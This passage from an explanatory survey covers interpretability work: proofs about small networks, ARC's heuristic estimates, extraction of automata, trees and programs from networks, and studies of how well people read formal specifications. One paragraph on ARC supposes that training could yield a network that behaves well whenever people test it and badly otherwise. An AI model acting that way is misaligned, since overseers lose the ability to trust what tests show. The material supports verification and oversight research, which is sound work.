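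Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross then studied networks that learn groups, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*. A group is a set of operations that we can combine, such as the eight ways of turning or flipping a square so that it fits its own outline. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They described an idealised network and used symmetry to prove that it always gives the right answer. They then calculated how much a trained network could differ from the ideal one and still be right.

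Gross told Filan that nearly all of the proof goes into showing that the trained network is close enough to the ideal one. The methods for showing this came from the Max-of-K work and needed no changes for modular addition or group operations, so they may be useful for many kinds of network. A short, understandable model exists for these tasks, and most of the work is in connecting it to the weights.

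### What changes in larger networks

Gross originally wanted to prove things about networks, but by 2025 he saw proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. When an AI system explains another network in words, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is right. We can check a proof and measure how short and tight it is, so proofs would give a system that produces explanations automatically a target that is difficult to cheat.

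He does not expect short proofs with useful bounds for language models as companies now train them. He thinks such a proof could do little more than run the model on every input, skipping near-duplicates such as two texts that differ only in a capital letter. He sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to retrain a model to make proofs easier, which could be worthwhile where the stakes are very high. Some of the noise does nothing anywhere in the network, and training might remove it. But noise can also come from a part of the network that does important work elsewhere, and developers would have to rearrange that part so that the interference has a known limit.

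In early 2025 Gross was also advising a project to build proofs from crosscoders. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof substitutes this description for the model and then bounds the resulting error. It checks how pairs of features affect each other instead of going through the inputs one by one. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and checking each takes roughly as much computation as running the model once, so the method saves work only when there are more than about 50 million inputs. Gross had not yet calculated whether it would take less computation than running the model on every input, and he thought the bounds would almost certainly be useless. He hoped researchers could at least use the pairs with the largest errors to find where the explanation was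 incomplete.

The crosscoder also shows that a description can contain more numbers than the network and still shorten the proof, as long as only a few of those numbers matter for each input. Proof length measures how much calculation an explanation saves, but not how long the explanation is, which also matters to someone reading it. Gross and colleagues did not test whether people who read a shorter proof understood the network better.

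A task like Max-of-K also has a right answer for every input, so it is clear what to prove. Filan asked how a proof that a language model performs well on average could settle worries about rare disasters, or about answers that only look good. Gross suggested proving something weaker over a very wide range of inputs, for example that another AI model would classify every output as harmless. If the proof were short enough, people could read it to learn why the outputs pass, and notice if the reason was bad. This approach again needs human readers, and nobody can try it until such proofs exist for language models.

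Average accuracy is a weak guarantee even for small networks. A lower bound of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, although the networks make only about 13,000 on average. The proofs divide the inputs into cases, so a user could give dangerous cases more weight. The bound might then be much worse.

Clock sums and groups have a lot of symmetry, which makes their proofs short. Gross expects similar symmetry in language, because a model should treat synonyms in much the same way. We can't infer from the experiments on small networks how much of a language model's behaviour is regular in this sense.

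### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC funded the Max-of-K work, but for large networks it prefers heuristic explanations. These treat anything without a known pattern as random. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the natural estimate if we know of no pattern in them. For the imaginary network with weights of +0.1 and −0.1, this approach gives an error of about 0.001 after four steps, whereas the proof had to allow for an error of 10.

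ARC tried this on one of the Max-of-K networks. The explanation roughly follows the proof that checks sequences with at most three different numbers, but it estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst. The resulting estimate was much closer to the network's true accuracy than the bounds from proofs that avoid running every sequence. Unlike those bounds, however, the estimate is not guaranteed to be at or below the true accuracy.

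Researchers need another way to grade explanations that come without a proof. ARC uses surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we accept it. These two amounts correspond to a proof's length and its tightness. Since both are in bits, we can add them to compare explanations of different lengths, which we cannot do with proofs.

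This is the sum that fell from 256 bits to 23 for the logic circuit that always outputs "true". If an explanation gives each of the 256 outputs a probability p of being "true", the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/p) bits. The pattern in the NOT gates hardly lowered the total because it shows only that the circuit's two halves tend slightly to disagree, which makes it a little more likely that at least one of them is "true". This raises p from 0.75 to about 0.78 and removes about 15 bits of surprise, roughly as many as it takes to state the pattern. Once the AND and OR gates show that the halves always disagree, p is 1 and no surprise remains, so the final 23 bits are the length of the explanation alone.

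We can be fairly sure that no explanation does much better than 23 bits, because the circuit's designer has told us that he chose the gates in one half at random and made the other half its exact negation. There should be no other pattern to find. Nobody has a similar account of what is inside a trained network. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, and looking for a better explanation only if the two don't match. By this standard, a plain list can be a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

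*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at ARC, describes more recent progress. ARC now wants to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, using no more computation than it would take to estimate it by running the network on a random sample of inputs. For multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, ARC has a method that does better than sampling. The method starts with the averages, the spread and some finer statistics of the inputs, and calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn.

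The method does not rely on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour. Suppose we want to know whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We test 1,000 of them and find that 520 have an even number and 480 an odd number. Extrapolating from this sample would give even a lead of 4 percentage points. ARC instead assumes that the untested numbers split equally unless there is a reason to expect otherwise, so the estimated lead is only 40 numbers out of about a billion. This matters for AI because training may produce a network that behaves well whenever people test it and badly at other times.

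Trained networks are not random, however, so the method will be wrong about them unless someone supplies the structure that training created. The researcher's best guess is that this information should be a compressed description of the network, so ARC would again be looking for something like a compact model. It may also be impossible to find the structure in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record the structure as it forms. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and the researcher writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

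## Experiments that extract automata, decision trees and programs from trained networks

Gross and colleagues worked out by hand how the Max-of-K networks find the largest number. Extraction methods automate this step. A program queries a trained network or reads its internal activity, and returns an automaton, a decision tree or code that should behave the same way. Researchers can then compare the extracted model's size with the network's and measure its fidelity by running both on the same inputs.

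### How L* learns an automaton

Suppose a lamp has one button. Every second somebody either presses the button or waits, and each press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The lamp starts off, so it is on after an odd number of presses. A two-state automaton describes the lamp completely, but suppose we can't see the wiring.

L*, Angluin's learning algorithm from 1987, recovers the automaton with two kinds of query. A membership query runs the system on a chosen sequence and records the result. An equivalence query compares a proposed automaton with the system and returns a sequence on which they differ, if there is one. L* keeps the results of its membership queries in an observation table:

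| Events so far | Lamp |
|---|---|
| none | off |
| wait | off |
| press | on |
| press, wait | on |
| press, press | off |

L* starts with the first three rows. The lamp is off at the start, which gives the first state. Waiting leaves it off, so L* provisionally treats "wait" as leading back to the same state. Pressing turns it on, so there must be a second state, and L* adds the last two rows to test each event there. Each result matches a state already in the table. Every state now has an arrow for each event, so L* proposes the two-state automaton. The equivalence query finds no difference, and L* stops after five membership queries.

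The first proposal can be wrong. Suppose the lamp burns out at the second press. The five rows stay the same, so L* proposes the same automaton, but the equivalence query now returns three presses as a counterexample. L* then adds a column that records whether the lamp is on after one more press. It is on when the extra press follows "none" but not when it follows "press, press", so these two rows can't belong to the same state, and L* adds a third state.

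L* in effect groups histories by their possible futures. Two histories lead to the same state if no continuation can tell them apart. The smallest correct automaton has one state for each group, as *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) explains. L* finds this automaton efficiently if it gets correct answers to its equivalence queries, but for neural networks there is generally no practical way to answer them exactly.

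### Automata from recurrent networks

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found a way to approximate the answers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. Weiss and colleagues built a second, cruder automaton from the network by dividing the possible state vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. They used a single sample from each region to decide where that state's arrows lead.

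Their program explores both automata in parallel. When the two classify a sequence differently, it runs the network on that sequence. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the cruder automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions. This check ensures that every counterexample is genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. The cruder automaton is not a sound abstraction, because one sample from a region doesn't show everything the network might do there.

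Weiss and colleagues began with the Tomita grammars, seven standard test languages whose automata have at most five states. They trained a network with two layers of 100 units on each language, and recovered the right automaton from every network in under two seconds. They then generated random automata with ten states and trained networks with 50, 100 or 500 units per layer to imitate them. The largest networks have more than two million weights. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, although one had 155. On random sequences of up to 1,000 symbols, the extracted automata matched the networks' outputs at least 99.8% of the time on average. An older method, which cuts every dimension of the state vector into equal intervals, often produced over 60,000 states for the same networks and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

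Balanced brackets are a harder test because recognising them at every depth requires counting without limit, which no finite automaton can do. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on about 44,600 sequences each, with brackets nested up to 11 deep. The extracted automata handled brackets up to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training sequences. When the researchers answered equivalence queries by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 or 3, and agreement fell to 87% for one network and 94% for the other. Sampling did worse because random sequences almost never contain deeply nested, balanced brackets.

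The search also found an unbalanced sequence that one network accepted, although this network had made no mistakes on its training data. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that this network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

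Extraction failed to produce a usable model of the email network. After about three minutes, L* generated a 134-state automaton that did little better than guessing on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to capture. Even so, an engineer would have learned from the attempt that the network was faulty, and would have had examples to start from.

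### Automata from transformers

A transformer processes the whole sequence at once, so it has no state vector that it updates from symbol to symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from that network. They tested 16 languages, with datasets of around a thousand sequences each. The automaton agreed with the transformer on every sequence for eight languages, on more than 95% for another four, and on between 69% and 76% for the last four, which the transformer had failed to learn.

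When the transformers had trouble with a language, the automata were large, with around 30 states where a correct automaton typically needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. The imitation may also have added complications. For the language of the lamp, usually called Parity, the recurrent network agreed with the transformer only half the time, yet the automaton extracted from it agreed 99.6% of the time. It is hard to see how the automaton could be so much more faithful than the network it came from, so this figure needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

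Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, left out the imitation. They treated the numbers just before the transformer's output as its state vector and applied the method of Weiss and colleagues directly. Their transformers had one layer and about 3,000 weights. They trained three on each of seven small languages, with sequences of 32 symbols, and extracted exactly the intended automaton in 19 of 21 cases. They then measured fidelity on the last ten positions of sequences with 100 symbols. Some of their results, averaged over three transformers each, show how little the success of an extraction can reveal on its own:

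| Language | Training examples | Transformer right | Automaton agrees with transformer | Intended automaton extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | valid and invalid | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of ones (Parity) | valid and invalid | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |
| Only ones | valid only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with a one | valid only | 42% | 100% | 0 of 3 |

For Parity, the transformers were right for about the first 17 symbols on average. The search tries short sequences first, so in two of three runs it found the correct two-state automaton and stopped. On long sequences the transformers no longer computed parity, and the automaton predicted their outputs no better than chance. Somebody who read the automaton would learn the intended task but be misled about how the transformer behaved on long sequences.

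The last two rows show the opposite. A transformer trained only on valid sequences has no examples of what follows a fatal mistake, such as a zero in the language of only ones. These transformers didn't learn to treat such sequences as invalid. The extracted automata reveal this error because they lack a state for invalid sequences, and they matched the transformers at every position in the fidelity test. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a common way of scoring such networks can give a perfect result even when the network has learned the wrong language.

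*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) goes in the other direction and studies how an automaton can give a network a head start in training. It uses L* with random walks in place of exact equivalence queries. Random walks are convenient, but the experiment with brackets suggests that random search can miss rare and important differences.

### Decision trees for controllers

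A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. In the tree for the warehouse robot's two-condition rule, the first question is whether there is an obstacle and, if there isn't, the second is whether the battery is low. Adding the four flags brings the rule to six conditions, but the tree grows to 14 questions because the questions about the flags must appear on different branches. Finding out what the robot does in one situation still takes at most six answers.

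VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracts such trees from networks that have learned to control something. The obvious approach would be to record what the network does and train a tree on the recordings. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a single mistake can lead it into situations that the network never met and that the recordings therefore don't cover. VIPER avoids this by letting the tree take control during training. Each round has four steps, which *MAVIPER* (2022) also describes:

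1. Run the latest tree (or the network itself, in the first round) and record the situations that come up.
2. Label each situation with the action that the network would choose, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing a situation more often if the worst action there would be more costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that did best.

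The third step uses the network's estimates of future reward. Suppose the robot can expect 10 points if it stops at an obstacle and −90 if it drives on, a difference of 100. In a clear aisle, it can expect 10 points if it goes and 9 if it stops, a difference of 1. VIPER is then 100 times as likely to draw the obstacle situation, so the tree learns about obstacles even if they are rare.

This makes the tree a better controller but not necessarily a better description of the network. The tree can disagree with the network in many clear aisles and lose hardly any reward. A supervisor who used it to predict when the robot will stop might be wrong quite often, so the tree's fidelity has to be measured separately from its reward.

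VIPER's trees could also be smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they are much smaller than those of DAGGER, an earlier method that ignores how serious each mistake is, but that other trees offer a better combination of size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for growing trees with many nodes. A person can always trace the questions that led to a particular action, but can't work through a deep tree unaided to explain what it will do.

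Another tool, dtControl, builds a decision tree from a table instead of a network. The table lists the actions permitted in each state, and a separate program has already proved that a controller that keeps to them is safe. If a state permits several actions, dtControl can choose whichever makes the tree smaller. The tree contains only actions that the table permits in each state, so the proof still applies. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with imitating a network, but it works only when the table is small enough to compute and store.

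### Programs from recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) introduced MIPS, a method that turns recurrent networks into short Python programs. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on 65,536 test examples. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour and looks for clusters in the state vectors. Finally, it assigns whole numbers or bits to the clusters and searches for a short formula that describes how these values change.

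One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time. Its state vectors formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, one for the digit of the answer and one for the carry. Without examples of human code, MIPS found the formulas for addition that children learn in school, written for binary numbers. The new carry, for instance, is 1 if at least two of the three inputs (the two digits and the previous carry) are 1.

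Simplifying the weights matters a good deal for readability. Another network had to add up the last five numbers it had read. Without the simplification, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483, with five variables that depend on each other in no obvious way. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs have five variables and about the same number of lines, so counting lines wouldn't show which is easier to understand.

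MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and three attempts to write a program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues did not intend the comparison to show that MIPS was better at programming, and it is now mainly of historical interest because language models have become much better at programming.

The 62 tasks were also favourable cases for extraction, because Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly and used tiny networks. The state vector contained a single number for 16 tasks and never more than 81. Even so, MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks. In some cases, noise in the state vectors put a few wrong entries into the table from which MIPS derives its formulas. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous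 quantities that didn't form clusters.

Searching for the right bits also takes much more computation as the number of bits grows, because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why it found a program that checks whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, but not one that does the same for the last four.

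### Programs from transformers

Researchers who want to extract code from transformers often use RASP, a small programming language with operations that match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which earlier positions to look at, another averages the values at those positions, and a third transforms the result at each position. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two ways to get a transformer with a known RASP program. One is to write the program first and compile it into weights, and the other is to restrict training to weights that correspond to a valid program. Neither helps with a transformer that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

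Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote each transformer as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear step can replace the network's layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer. But the program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so the program for a transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that made little difference to the output, and tried to replace the remaining calculations with simple standard ones.

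That transformer had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and only three lines of its program remained. These lines calculate each character's share of the string so far and choose the character with the largest share. For "abaca", the shares are 3/5 for *a* and 1/5 each for *b* and *c*, so the answer is *a*. A one-layer transformer trained on the same task gave an equivalent program.

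Huang and colleagues considered an extraction successful if, on at least 90% of random inputs, the program matched the transformer's predictions at every position that counted in training. They trained the transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols but measured agreement on inputs of up to 150. This is stricter than testing only on lengths seen in training, but a program that passes may still disagree with the transformer on up to 10% of random inputs.

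| Type of task | Transformers that also worked on longer inputs | Extracted successfully | Transformers that failed on longer inputs | Extracted successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For each task, the table counts only the transformer that performed best on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues argue that the failures are informative, because a transformer that relies on a collection of shortcuts has no short program to extract. This is plausible, but it means the method is least likely to work for the networks people most need to understand, those that behave unpredictably on new inputs. Failure is also an imperfect warning sign, since extraction failed for five networks that did handle longer inputs. For example, it worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep,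 but not for brackets nested up to 3 deep.

The number of lines also understates how much there is to read, because a line can contain a large table of numbers, such as a weight for every pair of symbols. In the program for sorting a list, the table gives higher weights to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the program picks the next number in order. Huang and colleagues worked this out by looking at a picture of the table, because none of their standard operations fitted it.

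### When a simplified model meets new inputs

Most of these studies measure fidelity on inputs much like the ones used for extraction. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested it on other inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which closing bracket comes next, using 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The transformers were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

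Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, which finds the matching opening bracket. In one version they kept only the four most important dimensions of the vectors that attention compares, judged from a sample of 1,000 training sequences. The simplified network's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements they often differed, because only the original still found the right bracket. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to fail on new arrangements too.

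A second simplification produced the opposite error. The original network spreads its attention over several positions but usually puts almost all of it on one. Friedman and colleagues moved all of the attention to the position that had the most. This made little difference except on deeply nested sequences, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original and so would have made the original look more reliable than it was. The simplification doesn't depend on a data sample, so a larger or more varied sample would not have prevented the error.

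Similar gaps appeared in larger networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions of these networks matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were larger where the network had to use one particular piece of information exactly, as in matching brackets, than where several nearby clues supported the same answer.

The warehouse robot's two-condition rule has the same weakness, because logs in which the flags are never all on don't show what happens when they are. To find out whether an extracted model can be trusted outside its test data, we have to test it on inputs that differ from that data in important ways, and we may not know which differences are important.

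### Explaining a network or replacing it

Fidelity matters because the network still controls the system while people read the extracted model. If the model replaces the network, there is no network left for it to misdescribe. Anything we prove about the model then holds for the system, provided that our assumptions about the system's environment are true and the computer runs the model correctly.

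A rule that explains the robot's behaviour poorly can still be a good controller. The two-condition rule is wrong about the robot when all four flags are on, which is when the robot drives at obstacles. If we replace the network with this rule, the robot stops at every obstacle, and the one-step proof from the rule also applies to the robot. The six-condition rule describes the robot more accurately but would be a worse replacement, because it would preserve the dangerous behaviour.

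Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for verifying programs, to prove that the program they extracted from a binary addition network correctly adds numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network, which might still make a mistake on some long number that nobody has tried. Anyone who needs a reliable adder can use the program instead of the network. Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees for a similar purpose, because trees are far easier to verify than networks.

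We still have to check that the replacement does the job well enough. A small tree may earn less reward than the network, and we can measure this directly without knowing how the network works. The replacement may also lose behaviour that was there for a good reason. If one of the robot's eight odd stops keeps it from blocking a fire exit, a robot that follows the two-condition rule will block the exit.

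If the goal is to replace a network, there is also less reason to imitate it. A program can search directly for the decision tree that earns the most reward, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* does. The network is then useful mainly as a source of good solutions when a direct search would take too long.

Networks are hardest to replace where they are most useful, such as in recognising objects in pictures. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that many readable controllers for video games depend on a separate neural network to find the objects on the screen. If the warehouse robot used a camera, we could replace the network that chooses its actions with the two-condition rule, but we would probably still need a network to detect obstacles. We could then prove that the robot stops whenever that network detects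 an obstacle, but not that the network detects every obstacle.

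## Experiments on whether people understand formal models

An extracted automaton or program can be small and faithful and still be of no use to the person reading it. Researchers have rarely tested whether readers understand such models. For their 2023 paper *STL*, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory searched ten years of publications on temporal logic and found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none reported a test on anyone other than its own authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being understandable.

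### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw the map of a simple grid game and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. Blue wins if it reaches the flag and returns home with it while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants had to say whether every plan that meets the specification wins, some of these plans lose, or no plan can meet it.

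The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how quantities such as a robot's position change over time. The operator G ("globally") means that something is true in every step of an interval, and F ("finally") means that it is true in at least one step. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not".

Here is an invented item of the same kind. On a six-by-six grid, blue starts in column 1, row 1, and at each step it moves one square or waits. Column 1 is home. The flag is in column 5, row 1, and a red player stands between them in column 3, row 1. The specification has three parts:

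| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| F₀₋₂₀ (x = 5 ∧ y = 1) | At some step from 0 to 20, blue is on the flag's square |
| ∧ F₀₋₂₀ (x = 1) | and at some step from 0 to 20, blue is at home |
| ∧ G₀₋₂₀ ¬(x = 3 ∧ y = 1) | and at every step from 0 to 20, blue is not on the red player's square |

This looks right, but blue is already at home at step 0, so the second part is true before blue has moved. Blue can go to the flag and stay there, so the correct answer is that some plans lose. To make blue return after reaching the flag, we have to put the second F inside the first:

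*F₀₋₂₀ ((x = 5 ∧ y = 1) ∧ F₀₋₂₀ (x = 1))*

The inner interval starts when blue reaches the flag, so blue may now get home as late as step 40. The part about the red player then has to cover 40 steps too. No plan could meet the specification if blue had only three steps to reach the flag, because the flag is four columns away.

After instructions and practice questions, each participant judged 30 items drawn from a set of 60. Each item showed a formula, indented text with every symbol translated into English, or a decision tree. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, a length Siu described to MIT News as no more than a paragraph.

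Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. But half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have averaged 50%.

Participants said they preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28).

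The number of symbols and the depth of nesting had no significant effect either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex items. Length may still matter, because all the items were tiny compared with the rules for a real robot. We can't infer from such a narrow range how people would cope with 500 symbols.

### Approving bad specifications

Participants were significantly more often right than wrong about specifications that guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true of specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented item, it is easy to picture blue walking around the red player, taking the flag and coming home, without noticing that the specification also allows a plan in which blue never comes back.

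This kind of error is bad for validation, which is meant to catch such specifications. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so low confidence was a weak sign of error. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong.

Winning has an exact definition in this game, so a model checker could have answered every question without human judgement. Siu and colleagues chose such a goal because they needed an objectively correct answer to compare with people's judgements. In practice, people are most needed where nobody can define the goal precisely, and a vaguer goal would probably make it harder to notice that a specification allows the wrong thing. On the other hand, real engineers would know their system and would lose more than a small bonus by being wrong. The researchers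 therefore don't use their 45% as an estimate of how well people validate real robots.

### Asking people to work through examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 adults and a similar game. Blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, and this time could answer only that blue always wins or that it might lose. The specifications were longer than before (43 to 97 symbols) and used words such as "always" and "eventually" for the operators.

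One group simply answered. The other two first had to draw paths on the map that met the specification. They needed three winning paths to answer that blue always wins, or one losing path to answer that it might lose. For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
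| Draw paths and have a program check them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, but this is not an improvement on the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers already gives 50%. The groups were small, with about 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who gave up. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with program-checked paths lowering accuracy by up to 6 percentage points or raising it by up to 16. Drawing paths may therefore help somewhat, but people who did so were still unreliable judges, even though they took twice as long.

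The paths also show that people can answer correctly without understanding the specification. When no program checked the paths, 34% of them broke the specification. When blue could lose, people who answered correctly were less likely to have drawn permitted paths than people who answered incorrectly. Some of those who answered correctly apparently did so by finding a losing path that the specification forbids.

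The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias may depend on the task. In the two groups that drew paths, approving a specification took more work than rejecting it, which could have counteracted the bias.

One participant's promising strategy was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught and see whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve looking for loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

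### Readers trained in logic

Most participants in both experiments were novices, and reading a formal model, like reading a circuit diagram, may take training. In studies of trained readers, participants did better but still made persistent errors.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, argue that readability is a key factor in whether people can work with a specification. They tested students taking a course on specification and verification, using Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic. The students were better at recognising the notation than at reasoning with it. According to Siu and colleagues, the students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

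Psychologists have long known that people make systematic mistakes when they reason about "if", "not" and "or" in ordinary language. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot set out to test whether people make the same mistakes in formal notation, in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998), whose experiments also used the Z notation, reports that they do. One such mistake is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the same terms as the rule. When we check the rule "if there is an obstacle, the robot stops", matching bias leads us to look at cases where the robot stopped, because the rule mentions stopping, although only a case where it kept going could break the rule.

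Trained readers also fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification was about familiar things. This weakens the case that meaningful names make a formal model readable, since readers may rely on what they know about brakes or batteries instead of on the model itself. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Short courses helped people read the notation, but not interpret it correctly.

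*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL without numerical time intervals. A talk on robot planning prompted the study, because the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in an audience with some knowledge of it pointed it out. The study surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating short formulas into English, the students got 23% or 24% wrong, depending on the year, and the researchers 15%. When translating English sentences into formulas, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

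Many of these errors came from specific misconceptions. In LTL, "red until green" means that red stays on until green comes on, and that green eventually comes on. About half of one year's students thought that red could stay on forever. Another common error was to leave out "always", which LTL writes as G. If an engineer writes the warehouse robot's safety property as "if there is an obstacle, the robot stops", without a G in front, the formula covers only the first moment of the run. The robot could then drive at every later obstacle without violating the formula.

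These figures are for single short formulas, which are much easier than the game. The survey also asked whether one sequence of events fits a formula, whereas the game requires the reader to consider every plan that fits. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the survey's answers about sequences and found a similar weakness. People were worse at recognising when a sequence broke a formula than when it fitted one.

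### Training, notation and tools

Supporters of formal methods can plausibly reply that people need better training, since even experts rarely practise checking a specification by hand and both experiments with the game lasted only one session. Hurley and colleagues point out that active learning in classrooms has usually shown its benefits over a semester or longer. But if people need years of experience to read formal models well, as Vinter's results suggest, the models will mostly help specialists, and someone who supervises a warehouse robot is unlikely to have that experience.

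Better notation can also fix particular misunderstandings. Greenman and colleagues found that students misread an operator called "after", which refers to the next moment, and had fewer problems once it was renamed "next_state". Translating everything into English is riskier because, as Vinter's work suggests, it encourages people to reason as they do in conversation. In the capture-the-flag experiment, translation made no measurable difference. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a formula with a short explanation of each part and considers adding a timeline, so that non-specialists can check what a language model has written.

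The most promising reply is to give people examples along with the formula. The program STL Debugger lets users write a formula, see examples of behaviour that fits it, and revise it if the examples surprise them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which used the program to describe dangerous traffic situations, reports that it helped even people with a background in logic. This is the developers' own experience rather than an experiment, but it fits what we know about where readers go wrong.

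*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users describe a kind of behaviour, turns the description into a query in temporal logic, and shows them video clips of an agent behaving that way. Participants with no training in logic were good at interpreting and writing these queries, although some said it was unclear which clips a very complex query would return. This is a much better result than in the game, but the task was also easier, because a query only has to find some examples of a behaviour, while a guarantee requires that there are no bad examples.

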